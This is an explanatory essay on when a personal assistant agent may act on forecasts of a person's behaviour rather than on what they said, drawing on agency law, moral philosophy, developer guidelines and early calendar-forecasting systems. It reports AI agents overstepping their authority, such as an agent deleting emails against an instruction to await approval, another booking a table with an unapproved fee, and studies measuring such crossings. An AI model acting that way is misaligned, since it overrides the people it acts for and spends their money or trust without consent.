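# When an Assistant Should Act on What a Person Will Probably Do Rather Than on What They Said

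## The choice between a person's word and a forecast

A software assistant that manages someone's calendar, email or errands has two sources of evidence about what that person will do. One is what the person has said, and the other is a forecast the assistant computes from the person's past behavior. The two usually agree. When they disagree, the assistant has to act on one of them or put off the choice.

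Suppose a woman has accepted an invitation to a project review on Thursday at 3 pm. Her assistant can read her calendar and mail, and it estimates from her record with similar meetings that there is a 90% chance she will miss this one. It could decline the invitation for her, ask her what she wants, send a reminder at 2:30, or do nothing. Any of these might be right. If she has quietly decided to skip the review, declining lets the organiser plan around her absence. If she is going to miss it because she loses track of time, she needs the reminder, and declining would treat her bad habit as if she had decided not to go.

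The woman is the *principal*, the usual term for the person an agent acts for. Her acceptance is a *stated commitment*, something she has said she will do, whether to the assistant, to another person or in a record such as a calendar. The 90% is a *behaviour forecast*, the probability the assistant assigns to her doing a given thing.

Products on the market already handle invitations. The columnist Casey Newton tried one of the Dots agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, and it turned down a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That was an easier case than the Thursday review, which the woman has already agreed to. Nothing suggests that Newton had promised the show anything, and the refusal protected what was already in his calendar.

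In the 1990s, designers disagreed about how much a program should do unasked. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favored what he called direct manipulation, in which people point at visible objects and immediately see the effects of reversible actions. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built interface agents, programs that learn a user's habits and take the initiative. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents their debates at two conferences. Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do, so that they would take responsibility for the result. One of the conferences, CHI 97 (1997), summarized his side for the press as saying that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". Maes answered that overloaded people have to delegate, and that she would not fix her own car however good its interface. But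 she also said that agents complement a good interface, and that she had kept to tasks where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she doubted that agents could always be right. Two years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed that a program should estimate how likely its user is to want a service and weigh the drawbacks before acting. Horvitz tried this in LookOut, a scheduling add-on for email. Agents now handle tasks where errors can do more harm. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites and that American subscribers can approve purchases inside ChatGPT. In The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee points out that a person can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an assistant that misunderstands may spend money, send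 an email or cancel a booking before anyone notices.

### What a 90% forecast means

A probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports something, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 100% (certain). A single Thursday cannot show whether the assistant's 90% estimate was right. If the woman attends the review after all, the estimate may still have been sound, since it left a 10% chance that she would.

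A long run of meetings can show whether the assistant's forecasts are reliable. A forecaster is *calibrated* when events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. To check the assistant, one collects all the meetings it gave her a 90% chance of missing and counts how many she missed. If she missed only six in ten, the assistant is overconfident, and the error affects every decision based on its forecasts. But good calibration does not settle what the assistant should do. If a calibrated assistant declined every meeting it gave her a 90% chance of missing, she would have attended about one in ten of the meetings it declined.

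### Meaning, wish and behaviour

An assistant can try to predict what a person's instruction meant, what the person wants, or what the person will do. In ordinary cases, all three predictions lead to the same action. For example, someone who types "book the usual table" means the one by the window, wants that table, and will eat there.

A person's instruction can easily differ from what she wants. Suppose a woman tells her assistant on Monday to decline everything on Thursday afternoon because she has a budget to finish. Her instruction is clear, but she gave it believing that a review was on Friday, when it is on Thursday afternoon. An assistant that understands her correctly will decline the review, which she wants to attend.

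Suppose someone's 2 pm call on Thursdays overruns nearly every week, so she will miss a review she wants to attend. A forecast that she will be absent is accurate, but it is a poor guide to her wishes. Conversely, someone who attends a weekly status call without fail might be someone who would be delighted to get out of it.

A person's behaviour can also be predictable when they have given no instruction. In *PersonalAlign* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps for their users, annotators sorted users' intents by how much a user would have to spell out. Some intents needed a full description because little or nothing like them appeared in the user's history. For others, a vague phrase was enough because the history supplied the details. Routine intents needed no words at all, because the agent could infer them from the time and the situation. If the woman orders the same curry every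 Friday at seven, the assistant can forecast the order with near certainty, but she may not want the assistant to place it. The agent in *Act2Intention* (2026) predicts a phone user's next task from past tasks, the user's profile and the time, then asks the user to confirm it. The confirmation catches errors, and it also turns a guess about what the user will do into a statement of what the user wants done.

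Past behaviour is still evidence of what a person wants, and often the best available. *PEARL* (2026) deals with overlapping calendar invitations, where an agent has to infer from its principal's earlier decisions which of two meetings they would rather attend.

Before it declines the review, then, the assistant needs to estimate the *goal probability*, the probability that the woman wants this particular action taken. This can be much lower than the behaviour forecast of 90%. If, to use invented figures, there were a hundred Thursdays like this one, she would miss the review on ninety. On fifty of those, the earlier call has overrun and she is sorry to be absent. On another twenty-five, she has decided to skip the review but means to tell the organiser herself, because he is a friend and an automatic refusal would look rude. She would be glad to find the meeting declined on only the remaining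 fifteen, so the goal probability is 15%.

How high the goal probability has to be depends on the stakes, which are usually taken into account by calculating *expected value*, the average of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose declining saves her five minutes if she wanted to decline, but loses her an hour to apologies and rescheduling if she didn't. With a goal probability of 15%, declining loses her about fifty minutes on average compared with doing nothing (0.15 × 5 − 0.85 × 60). Even at 90%, it loses her a minute and a half (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60). A reminder that she can dismiss in two seconds needs far weaker evidence. Horvitz's principle was that a program should act unprompted only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting.

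### What the forecast collides with

The only commitment discussed so far has been an accepted invitation. People say other kinds of things to and around their assistants, and a forecast is relevant to each in a different way.

A person who says "Book me on the 6:10 train" is commanding the assistant to do something now. If the assistant expects her to oversleep, it has a reason to mention the 7:40, but it should still book the 6:10 if she wants it, because she is entitled to risk wasting the ticket.

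When a person mentions that she is going to the gym on Thursday, she is reporting a plan, which she can drop without letting anybody down. Her remark and the forecast are then both evidence about whether she will go, and the forecast may well be the better evidence.

When a person makes a promise, someone else relies on it. If she has told a colleague that she will present his figures at the review, he stops preparing to present them himself. A forecast that she probably won't do it makes it more urgent for the assistant to raise the matter with her, but doesn't cancel her obligation to him. An accepted invitation falls somewhere between a plan and a promise, depending on the person and the office. Some people click "accept" to clear the notification, while others would never accept and then fail to appear.

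A standing instruction covers a whole class of cases in advance, and it is often hard to tell whether the person gave one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, consider an assistant that offers to turn down cold sales pitches from now on. In one history the user agrees. In another the user moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, only the user who agreed has authorised a refusal, even if both dislike sales pitches equally. Chen and colleagues built 160 such scenarios and gave an agent credit only if it acted where the user had accepted the proposal and asked where the user had ignored it, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score nothing. With ordinary memory systems, no agent managed both in more than 23% of the pairs. Adding the text of past proposals, without noting whether the user had accepted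 them, mostly made results worse. One agent went from carrying out 26% of the ignored proposals to carrying out 53%. The four models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may well score higher. Still, better knowledge of a user's tastes would not by itself fix the problem, because a user can like an outcome without having authorised it.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. It started deleting them. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and the agent appears to have lost the instruction when it condensed a much larger inbox to fit its working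 memory. Nothing in that account suggests that the agent was acting on a forecast of what Yue wanted. But even if it had kept her instruction and predicted with perfect accuracy which emails she would have deleted, it would still have been prohibited from deleting them until she approved.

People also make rules to restrain their later selves. On Sunday the woman tells her assistant not to let her cancel Thursday's physiotherapy, whatever she says on the day. She made the rule because she expected to want to cancel, so a 90% forecast that she will try is no sign that the rule is out of date. Asking her on Thursday wouldn't settle the matter either, because she made the rule to override what she would say then.

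### Asking too much and presuming too much

An assistant can fail its principal by holding back. If it does nothing about the Thursday review, the organiser waits for someone who was never likely to come. If it asks about every invitation, the principal has to read every question and still make every decision herself. A *confirmation* is a question the assistant asks the principal before acting, and *needless asking* is requesting confirmation when acting without it would have been right. Horvitz listed poor timing among the main faults of interface agents and warned against bothering users needlessly.

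*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do, et al., 2026) offers some evidence on how much timing matters. In the study, 30 students and professionals considered scenarios in which an agent helped someone unasked. They were willing to accept correct help that competed with the user's ongoing work only 26.7% of the time. When the agent did the work during idle hours, they accepted it 97.8% of the time, even though the output needed correcting the next morning. And 64.4% preferred the later slot even when immediate help would have taken ten minutes to review and interrupted nothing else.

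The opposite failure is *overreach*, an action outside what the principal has authorised, whether or not it does harm. Fear of overreach keeps some people from using personal agents at all. Hed Kovetz, for example, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love an agent to handle his email and bills but worries, among other things, that it might go beyond his instructions.

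One of the scenarios that Oh and colleagues used shows why the words "whether or not it does harm" matter in that definition. A user who takes a language class tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder to the calendar. On the second day the agent proposes a session, waits for a yes and adds it. On the fourth day it adds a session and a reminder first and reports them afterwards. The material is right and nothing clashes. Across the study's scenarios of this type, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes about approval to ignoring them. One participant saw no major harm but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested". When an agent went back to respecting the user's wishes, trust only partly recovered. It ended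 at an average of 3.43, a full point below where it had started, although participants rated the agent's final step as appropriate. Participants were reading logs of somebody else's week, so the figures may not carry over to someone who has come to rely on an assistant over months.

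## Deciding whether a forecast may set a commitment aside

If overreach means acting outside what the principal has authorised, an assistant has to work out what that is before it assesses its forecast. People rarely say this explicitly. The woman with the Thursday review gave her assistant access to her calendar and mail, and perhaps told it to keep her week under control, but she never said whether it could withdraw an acceptance.

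### What the law lets an agent assume

Courts have long faced the same problem with human agents such as auctioneers and lawyers. In the United States they often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, reproduces section 2.02, on the scope of an agent's authority. Agents may do what is designated or implied in the "manifestations" of the principal, the person they act for, meaning anything she says or does that conveys her wishes. They may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. Their authority depends on how they reasonably understand her words and objectives when they decide how to act. If they know that she uses a word in an unusual sense, that sense applies. Otherwise they must interpret her words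 as a reasonable person in their position would, given the circumstances they know about.

A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. An agent sent to buy first-edition gaming books for a man called Paul may sign a purchase contract, but not one that sends Paul's unrelated claims over bullying at school to arbitration. Incidental authority can still reach further than a principal expects. *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms, although they had probably never thought about the wrapping.

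Under section 2.02, the assistant may not decline the Thursday review, because the only relevant thing the woman has done is accept it. Keeping her calendar in order plausibly includes pointing out that her 2 pm call tends to overrun, and perhaps drafting a request for a later start, but telling the organiser that she won't come changes the commitment itself.

A better forecast wouldn't give the assistant the authority it lacks. Section 2.01 requires the agent to reasonably believe, in accordance with the principal's manifestations, that she wishes it to act as it does. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) splits this into two checks: whether the belief is reasonable, and whether it is based on her manifestations. At a goal probability of 15%, the assistant fails the first check. At 95% it might pass the first but would fail the second, because its belief would rest on her attendance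 record, and she didn't miss meetings to communicate anything to the assistant.

If she had said in January "turn down the meetings I'm not going to make", though, her attendance record would matter a great deal, because she would have made her likely absence the condition for declining. The assistant would be using the forecast to apply an instruction she had given. Her response to the assistant's past actions can count too. If the assistant had declined five similar meetings and told her each time, and she had read the notices without objecting, it would have some grounds for declining a sixth. Her silence after a single proposal, as in the sales-pitch scenarios of Chen and colleagues, is much weaker evidence.

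Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act as substitutes, using their own judgement of what is best for someone. An agent has to interpret instructions as the principal would wish at the time of acting. An assistant that declined the review because it thought a free afternoon would do the woman good would be acting as a substitute.

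Under the doctrine of apparent authority in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent without real authority can still affect its principal's legal position if an outsider reasonably believes it has authority and the principal's own conduct is the source of that belief. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a designer can borrow these rules as a standard but can't assume that they bind the software. They are still a good guide to how other people will interpret an assistant's actions. The organiser of the project review will take a refusal sent from her account as her own, and he may give her slot to someone else.

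Some assistants already stretch a narrow request into a wider one. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) describes how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. Yeh may well have wanted dinner, but the assistant could have found a table without booking it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of boundary and found that they crossed it in about a fifth of runs, including harmless crossings. The tests left the forbidden actions technically possible because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it.

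### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, tells a model to look past the literal wording of an instruction to its intent and context, including the user's history where available. But the model must not pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model may suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague itself.

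For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and model about which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London. The model first repeats the plan back, including flight dates, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings, and asks whether to go ahead. Once the user agrees, the model must keep to that scope, and "no exceptions apply", even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the model has to ask for it.

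OpenAI added the scope rules in September 2025, and its latest revision, in August 2026, mainly concerned other matters, such as teenage users and false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The same notes describe the agreement between user and model as "explicit or implicit", which leaves open how much a user can agree to through behavior alone. On matters of style, a user's history can override OpenAI's lowest tier of defaults even if the user says nothing. It would be rash to assume the same of the scope rules, since OpenAI puts them in the highest tier, which users cannot override.

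*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, relies more on judgement. It asks the model to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A model asked to fix one bug should point out others it notices, because the user presumably wants working code, but it need not fix them. It should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. By analogy, an assistant that expects the woman to miss Thursday's review should mention the problem and leave her acceptance in place.

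Both companies' rules would probably lead to the same behaviour on Thursday, but they could differ on smaller things. Askell and colleagues warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. An assistant trained on their document might treat a trivial unrequested step as part of the job, while one trained on OpenAI's would have to ask first. Neither company says that its models always behave as described.

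When an instruction itself looks like a mistake, OpenAI wants the model to check before it does anything with serious consequences. This applies to the woman who told her assistant to decline everything on Thursday afternoon because she thought the review was on Friday. The assistant's belief about what she wants justifies waiting and asking her, but not quietly keeping the review.

### Professor Procrastinate

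Sometimes the principal does hand over the decision, by telling the assistant to answer invitations for her or by asking it whether she should accept one. The assistant then has to work out how her probable behaviour affects the right answer, which is the subject of a well-known puzzle in moral philosophy.

*Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, describes the case of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because the book would be reviewed very late or not at all. If he declines, someone less qualified will review the book on time.

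Jackson and Pargetter think Procrastinate should decline. They are *actualists*, who judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it. *Possibilists* judge an option by whether it is part of the best course of action open to the person over time, so they say he should accept and then write.

The possibilist's main complaint is that actualism lets people off too lightly. Only his own choices keep Procrastinate from writing the review, and it seems odd that he can escape a duty by being the sort of man who would neglect it. The actualist can answer that possibilist advice does harm, because Procrastinate would accept and then not write, leaving the editor without a review. Jackson and Pargetter also agree that he ought to accept and write, taken as a single course of action, but they deny that he therefore ought to accept. They must then reject a principle that many philosophers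 find obvious, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

Other philosophers have looked for a position in between. Douglas Portmore, for example, asks what a person can secure by forming a resolution now. If Procrastinate could form a resolution today that would lead him to finish the review, he should form it and accept. Otherwise, he should decline.

Procrastinate can decide whether to write the review, but an assistant answering for him has to predict whether he will. A possibilist can agree that other people should plan around his failings, as an editor who knows him well would by asking someone else. So if he has truly delegated the decision, the assistant should use its forecast.

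Suppose, using invented figures, that a prompt review is worth 10 if Procrastinate writes it and 6 if the second choice does, and that no review is worth 0. Declining yields 6. Accepting yields 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that he writes the review if he accepts, so accepting is better only if *p* is above 60%. If *p* is 10%, accepting yields 1.

But *p* depends partly on what the assistant does next. The 10% comes from occasions when nobody helped him. If the assistant can keep two mornings free, put the first chapter in front of him and agree an early deadline with the editor, *p* might rise to 70%, and accepting would yield 7. An assistant that declines because it forecasts failure, without considering whether it could prevent it, is assuming that its help would make no difference.

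If Procrastinate has only asked the assistant to manage his mail, it should show him his record, for example that he has accepted four reviews and delivered none, and let him answer the invitation himself. He may want to decline, but he may also want to accept and keep his word this time. Declining on his behalf would take that chance away.

Procrastinate can decline on Monday without upsetting any plans, but the woman with the Thursday review has already said yes. By the time she drops out, the organiser has built an agenda around her, so a forecast that would have been a good reason to refuse the invitation is a weaker reason to withdraw.

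### Whether a person's word is only evidence

One could object that her acceptance should get no special treatment. It is evidence of whether she will attend on Thursday, and the assistant has already used it. She attended one in ten of the similar meetings she had accepted, and once the forecast includes that rate, her acceptance seems to add nothing more.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that an intention is a commitment, and that it has functions a prediction can't serve. It settles a question so that the person can stop deliberating, lets her make further plans around it, and rules out options that conflict with it. People need this because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Having decided to attend the review, the woman prepares two slides, turns down a dentist's appointment at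 3 pm and books a later train. If her assistant treats Thursday at 3 pm as 90% likely to be free and gives the slot to the dentist, it undoes the plans she made around her decision.

Bratman thinks people can intend to do something without being confident that they will do it. He describes intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and ride straight past. He has no settled belief that he will stop, yet he still intends to. But he thinks it would be irrational to intend to stop while believing that he won't. It would help the cyclist more to remind him at the right corner than to cancel his plan. If the assistant is confident that the woman will miss the review, Bratman's argument also gives it a reason to tell her, because she may be planning her afternoon around a belief that she would give up if she saw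 the figures.

Berislav Marušić goes further in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as quit smoking or keep a marriage vow, while knowing that many who try it fail. If they consult only the statistics, it seems they can't promise sincerely. Marušić replies that whether they will succeed is up to them, so they may answer that question by considering what they have reason to do. They can then rationally believe that they will keep their word, even though an observer with the same evidence would doubt it. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, he argues that people who treat their own future conduct purely as something to predict are evading responsibility for it.

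Evidentialists reject this. In *Evidentialism* (1985), Richard Feldman and Earl Conee hold that a belief is justified only if it fits the evidence the person has. A resolution is evidence, but so is the record of earlier resolutions. Someone who has broken nine out of ten isn't justified in being confident about the next one merely because she has good reasons to keep it, since she had good reasons the other times too. She can still resolve to go and do her best while expecting to find it hard, and that expectation will lead her to set an alarm. Marušić's view partly answers this, since a promise to try is less than a promise, and a spouse who offered only to try would have offered the wrong thing. But the evidentialist seems to be right about what to believe, at least when the earlier failures were very similar.

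The assistant can remain neutral here, because Marušić's permission to believe beyond the evidence belongs to the person whose action is in question. The woman is the one who has to get to the review, so the assistant should forecast as accurately as it can and prepare for her absence. Bratman's point still holds, because it concerns who may reopen a decision. An assistant can be quite sure that someone will fail to carry out a plan and still have no right to change it. People also misjudge their own preferences, so the assistant has reason to check what the woman wants, but the decision is still hers.

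### When someone else has a claim

The woman's promise to present her colleague's figures at the review gives him a claim against her, which he can waive but she can't. Being likely to break the promise doesn't release her from it, because then the least reliable people would have the fewest obligations.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) distinguishes two duties. Someone who has led another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent the losses he would suffer if it didn't happen, and a timely warning may be enough. Someone who has deliberately given an assurance that the other person wanted must do what she said, unless he agrees otherwise. If the woman tells her colleague on Monday that she may not make it, he has time to prepare, and she has met the duty to prevent loss. But she still owes him the presentation until he says he doesn't mind.

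A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would dispute the last step. On that view, the promise matters because people rely on it, and the woman should withdraw early if doing so leaves everybody better off. Even so, the result depends heavily on when her colleague hears. The forecast is far more useful to her on Monday than at half past two on Thursday, when neither a warning nor a release would help him much.

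The assistant should tell the woman its forecast early and mention that her colleague is counting on her, rather than tell the colleague itself. He has an interest in knowing, and Askell and colleagues want a model to consider the wellbeing of people it isn't acting for, but they don't ask it to represent those people's interests. An estimate that she will let him down is also information about her that she hasn't chosen to share. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may not communicate its principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes. There is also a fair chance that the forecast is wrong, and then telling the colleague would damage her reputation even though she was going to keep her commitment.

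### Rules made against a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In a *Ulysses contract*, someone similarly restricts her own later choices because she doesn't trust what she expects to want then. The woman's Sunday rule against cancelling Thursday's physiotherapy is an example. An assistant that dropped the rule because it expected her to try to cancel would defeat the rule's purpose, just as the crew would have if they had untied Ulysses because he begged.

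The right response is less clear when she actually asks. The default rules favour her Thursday request. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, whatever the two have agreed, apart from special cases such as powers that secure someone else's interest. She can also arrange in writing for an agent's authority to survive her loss of mental capacity, but being tired on a Thursday is not a loss of capacity. OpenAI also has later instructions override earlier ones from the same person. Applied mechanically, this would prevent anyone from binding herself through an assistant, because every request to cancel would override the rule meant to stop it.

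A more serious version of the case arises in psychiatry. Some people with bipolar disorder want to write directives while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they refuse. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analysed the views of 565 people in Britain with the condition. About four in five favoured such directives, and most of those said one reason was that illness distorts their thinking. Their argument for following the earlier decision depends on the person's judgement being impaired during the episode in a way she recognises when well. Someone who has merely changed her mind has no such impairment, and her later view may be better informed.

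In the physiotherapy case, the assistant should consider whether the woman's reason for cancelling on Thursday is the kind she meant to guard against when she made the rule on Sunday. If she says she is tired or behind with work, it is, and the assistant should decline to cancel and remind her why she made the rule. If she has a fever, or the physiotherapist has told her to rest the joint, the rule doesn't apply. It helps if the assistant asked on Sunday what should count as an exception. In every case, the assistant should leave her able to phone the clinic herself, because she asked only for an obstacle to cancelling.

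The forecast that does matter here is whether she would go if the assistant refused to cancel. If she would stay at home anyway, the clinic loses a slot it could have offered to someone else, and she may have to pay for the missed appointment. This is the same problem as Procrastinate's, with the appointment in place of the review. A rule that only turns cancellations into missed appointments isn't doing what she wanted, and the assistant should tell her so at a calm moment, such as the following Sunday.

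### When an old statement has lapsed

The woman's statements so far have all been current, but assistants also accumulate old ones. For example, someone who accepted a weekly review in March may have changed teams in October and still have the series in her calendar because nobody removed it.

Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which it should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A forecast can legitimately contribute to that conclusion. But the rule only ends the agent's permission to act on the old statement; it doesn't authorize the agent to do the opposite. Suppose the woman told her assistant to accept every invitation from her manager, and the manager has since moved to another company and now sends invitations to sales events. The assistant should stop accepting them automatically,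 but it has no authority to decline them on her behalf, so it should leave them for her until she gives it a new rule.

Old permissions can do harm if nobody reviews them. DeMott observes that a principal's general consent stays in the background and can bind her to transactions that she would by then prefer to avoid. OpenAI deals with this by requiring every scope of autonomy to include a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one. But when a model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject within a conversation, OpenAI says it should assume that the earlier context still applies where that is plausible, taking into account how much time has passed. The two rules are reasonably compatible, because wrongly relying on an old permission can spend someone's money, which is worse than wasting a sentence or two on an old topic.

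Missed meetings alone are poor evidence that an acceptance no longer stands, since an earlier call may have run over. A better test is whether the reason for the original statement still holds. Her reason for accepting disappeared when she changed teams, even if she had attended every meeting until that week.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), which Bratman wrote with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack, describes an artificial agent that normally discards any option that conflicts with its existing plans. A separate filter override mechanism checks for conditions important enough to reopen a plan. If the mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans are of little use, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent carries on with plans that no longer make sense. A calendar assistant could treat a change of team or manager,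 or a cancelled project, as such a condition and ask the woman once about the whole series.

### What a forecast may do to each kind of statement

| Statement | What a forecast may do | Where the positions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A command to act now, such as booking the 6:10 train | Prompt a remark, or a question before a costly step. It may not replace the command. | OpenAI and Askell and colleagues both let a model object and leave the decision to the user. Askell and colleagues leave more to the model's judgement. |
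| A choice the principal has fully delegated, such as whether to accept a book review | Decide the answer, once the assistant has considered whether its own help would change the outcome. | Actualists would decline for Procrastinate. Possibilists hold that he himself ought to accept and write. |
| A reported plan, such as going to the gym | Replace the statement as an estimate of what will happen. It may not cancel anything booked for the plan. | Evidentialists would expect the likelier outcome. Bratman would keep the plan as a fixed point until the person reconsiders it. |
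| An accepted invitation | Prompt a question or a reminder. | Some offices treat acceptance as close to a promise, others as a polite reply. |
| A promise to another person | Prompt an early warning to the principal. It does not count against the other person's claim. | Scanlon requires the other person's consent to a change. A strict consequentialist would weigh the results. |
| A standing instruction | Help to decide whether a case falls under it. It may not create an instruction. | OpenAI accepts implicit agreement without fixing how much behaviour can convey. The Restatement requires a manifestation by the principal. |
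| A rule the principal made to bind her later self | Nothing, if the rule foresaw the behaviour. It may prompt a later conversation about whether the rule works. | The Restatement and OpenAI favour the latest instruction. Supporters of Ulysses contracts favour the earlier one when the later judgement is impaired. |
| An old statement whose reason may have gone | Help to show that it has lapsed, so that the assistant stops acting on it and asks. It may not authorise the opposite action. | OpenAI ends permissions at a set time. Under the Restatement, they can also end when circumstances change. |

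## Forecasting what the person will do, and checking the forecast

The simplest way to forecast whether someone will miss a meeting is to calculate how often they have missed similar ones. If the woman has accepted ten meetings like Thursday's review and missed nine, the estimated chance that she will miss the next one is 90%. Ten meetings is a short record, though. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary absence and one imaginary attendance before dividing, which gives 10/12, or 83%. The correction matters less as the record grows. With ninety absences in a hundred meetings, the rule gives 89%.

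The answer also depends on which meetings count as similar. She may have missed nine of her last ten Thursday meetings but only three of her last twelve project reviews, and this meeting belongs to both groups. A narrower group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer meetings. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002) describes how an email program called Priorities handled this when predicting how soon an absent user would return to their desk. It looked up earlier absences at the same time of day, on the same kind of day and with the same calendar status. If it found too few, it widened the group step by step.

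### Two early forecasters

Coordinate, the Microsoft Research system the paper is named after, learned from the data which details mattered. It recorded the properties of every appointment in a user's Outlook calendar, including its time, length, subject, place, organiser and number of invitees, whether it recurred, and whether the user had accepted it. It also looked up whether the other people were the user's managers, peers or staff.

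To learn from past appointments, Coordinate needed a record of which ones the user had attended. It estimated this roughly from activity on the user's computer, marking a meeting as missed if the machine was busy for much of it and as attended if the machine was idle. This rule would fail for video calls, which people attend from the same computer. The user could correct the estimates on a form. A learning program then searched for the *Bayesian network* that best explained the record. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. Given the details of a new appointment, it yields a probability that the user will attend.

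The most useful details included whether the invitation came from a mailing list or a person, how long the meeting was, how many people were invited, and how the user had responded.

Horvitz and colleagues tested the attendance model on one person's calendar, which held 659 appointments from October 2001 to March 2002. They trained it on the first 559, and it correctly predicted whether the person would attend for 92 of the last 100. The person attended 64% of all the appointments, so always guessing "will attend" would have been right about 64 times if the last 100 were typical. The improvement is large, but it comes from a single user, and with only 100 test cases the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. The 92% also measures only whether each forecast fell on the right side of 50%, not whether the model's probabilities were calibrated.

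Coordinate used the attendance forecast to predict when somebody would be back at their desk. It worked out the chance of a return by a given time if the user was in the meeting, and again if they had skipped it, then averaged the two:

P(back by *t*) = *p* × P(back by *t* if attending) + (1 − *p*) × P(back by *t* if not attending)

Here *p* is the probability that the user attends the meeting. Suppose they have a 10% chance of being at their desk by 1:45 if they attend and an 80% chance if they skip it. If *p* is 30%, their overall chance of being there by then is 59%.

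The designers wanted such forecasts mainly to decide when and how to pass on messages. Coordinate later became part of the Assistant, a system that ran for several years outside the office of Eric Horvitz, then a laboratory director at Microsoft. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it predicted which meetings he was likely to skip and let other people "pencil in" meetings at those times. Pencilling in a meeting is a cautious use of a forecast because the person still chooses between the two meetings.

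Elizabeth Mynatt and Joe Tullio of Georgia Tech built Ambush, a calendar extension that showed colleagues how likely someone was to attend an event. They drew its Bayesian network by hand after interviewing students and faculty. *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars* (Tullio, Goecks and colleagues, 2002) describes Ambush's successor, Augur. In Augur's network, attendance depends on the event's importance, the importance of any clashing event, and the person's availability. Importance depends on factors such as the type of event, the person's role in it, and whether it recurs.

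A hand-drawn network can make forecasts on the first day, before there is any record to learn from, and Augur could then adjust it to each user's habits. But its designers had to decide in advance what mattered, and Augur couldn't observe some of those things directly. It couldn't track users' locations, for example, and it had to infer an event's type and place from the wording of the calendar entry. It got the type right 80% of the time and the place 82% of the time. Attendance forecasts built on these inputs could be more or less accurate than the inputs themselves.

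### Why statements predict imperfectly

The seven people in the workgroup that first used Augur attended only 52% of 381 calendar entries over two months. They had never intended to attend some of these events, since people keep routine meetings in their calendars as reminders of what is going on, or because deleting them is a nuisance. They missed others because of scheduling conflicts, and 12% of the missed events clashed with one that the person did attend.

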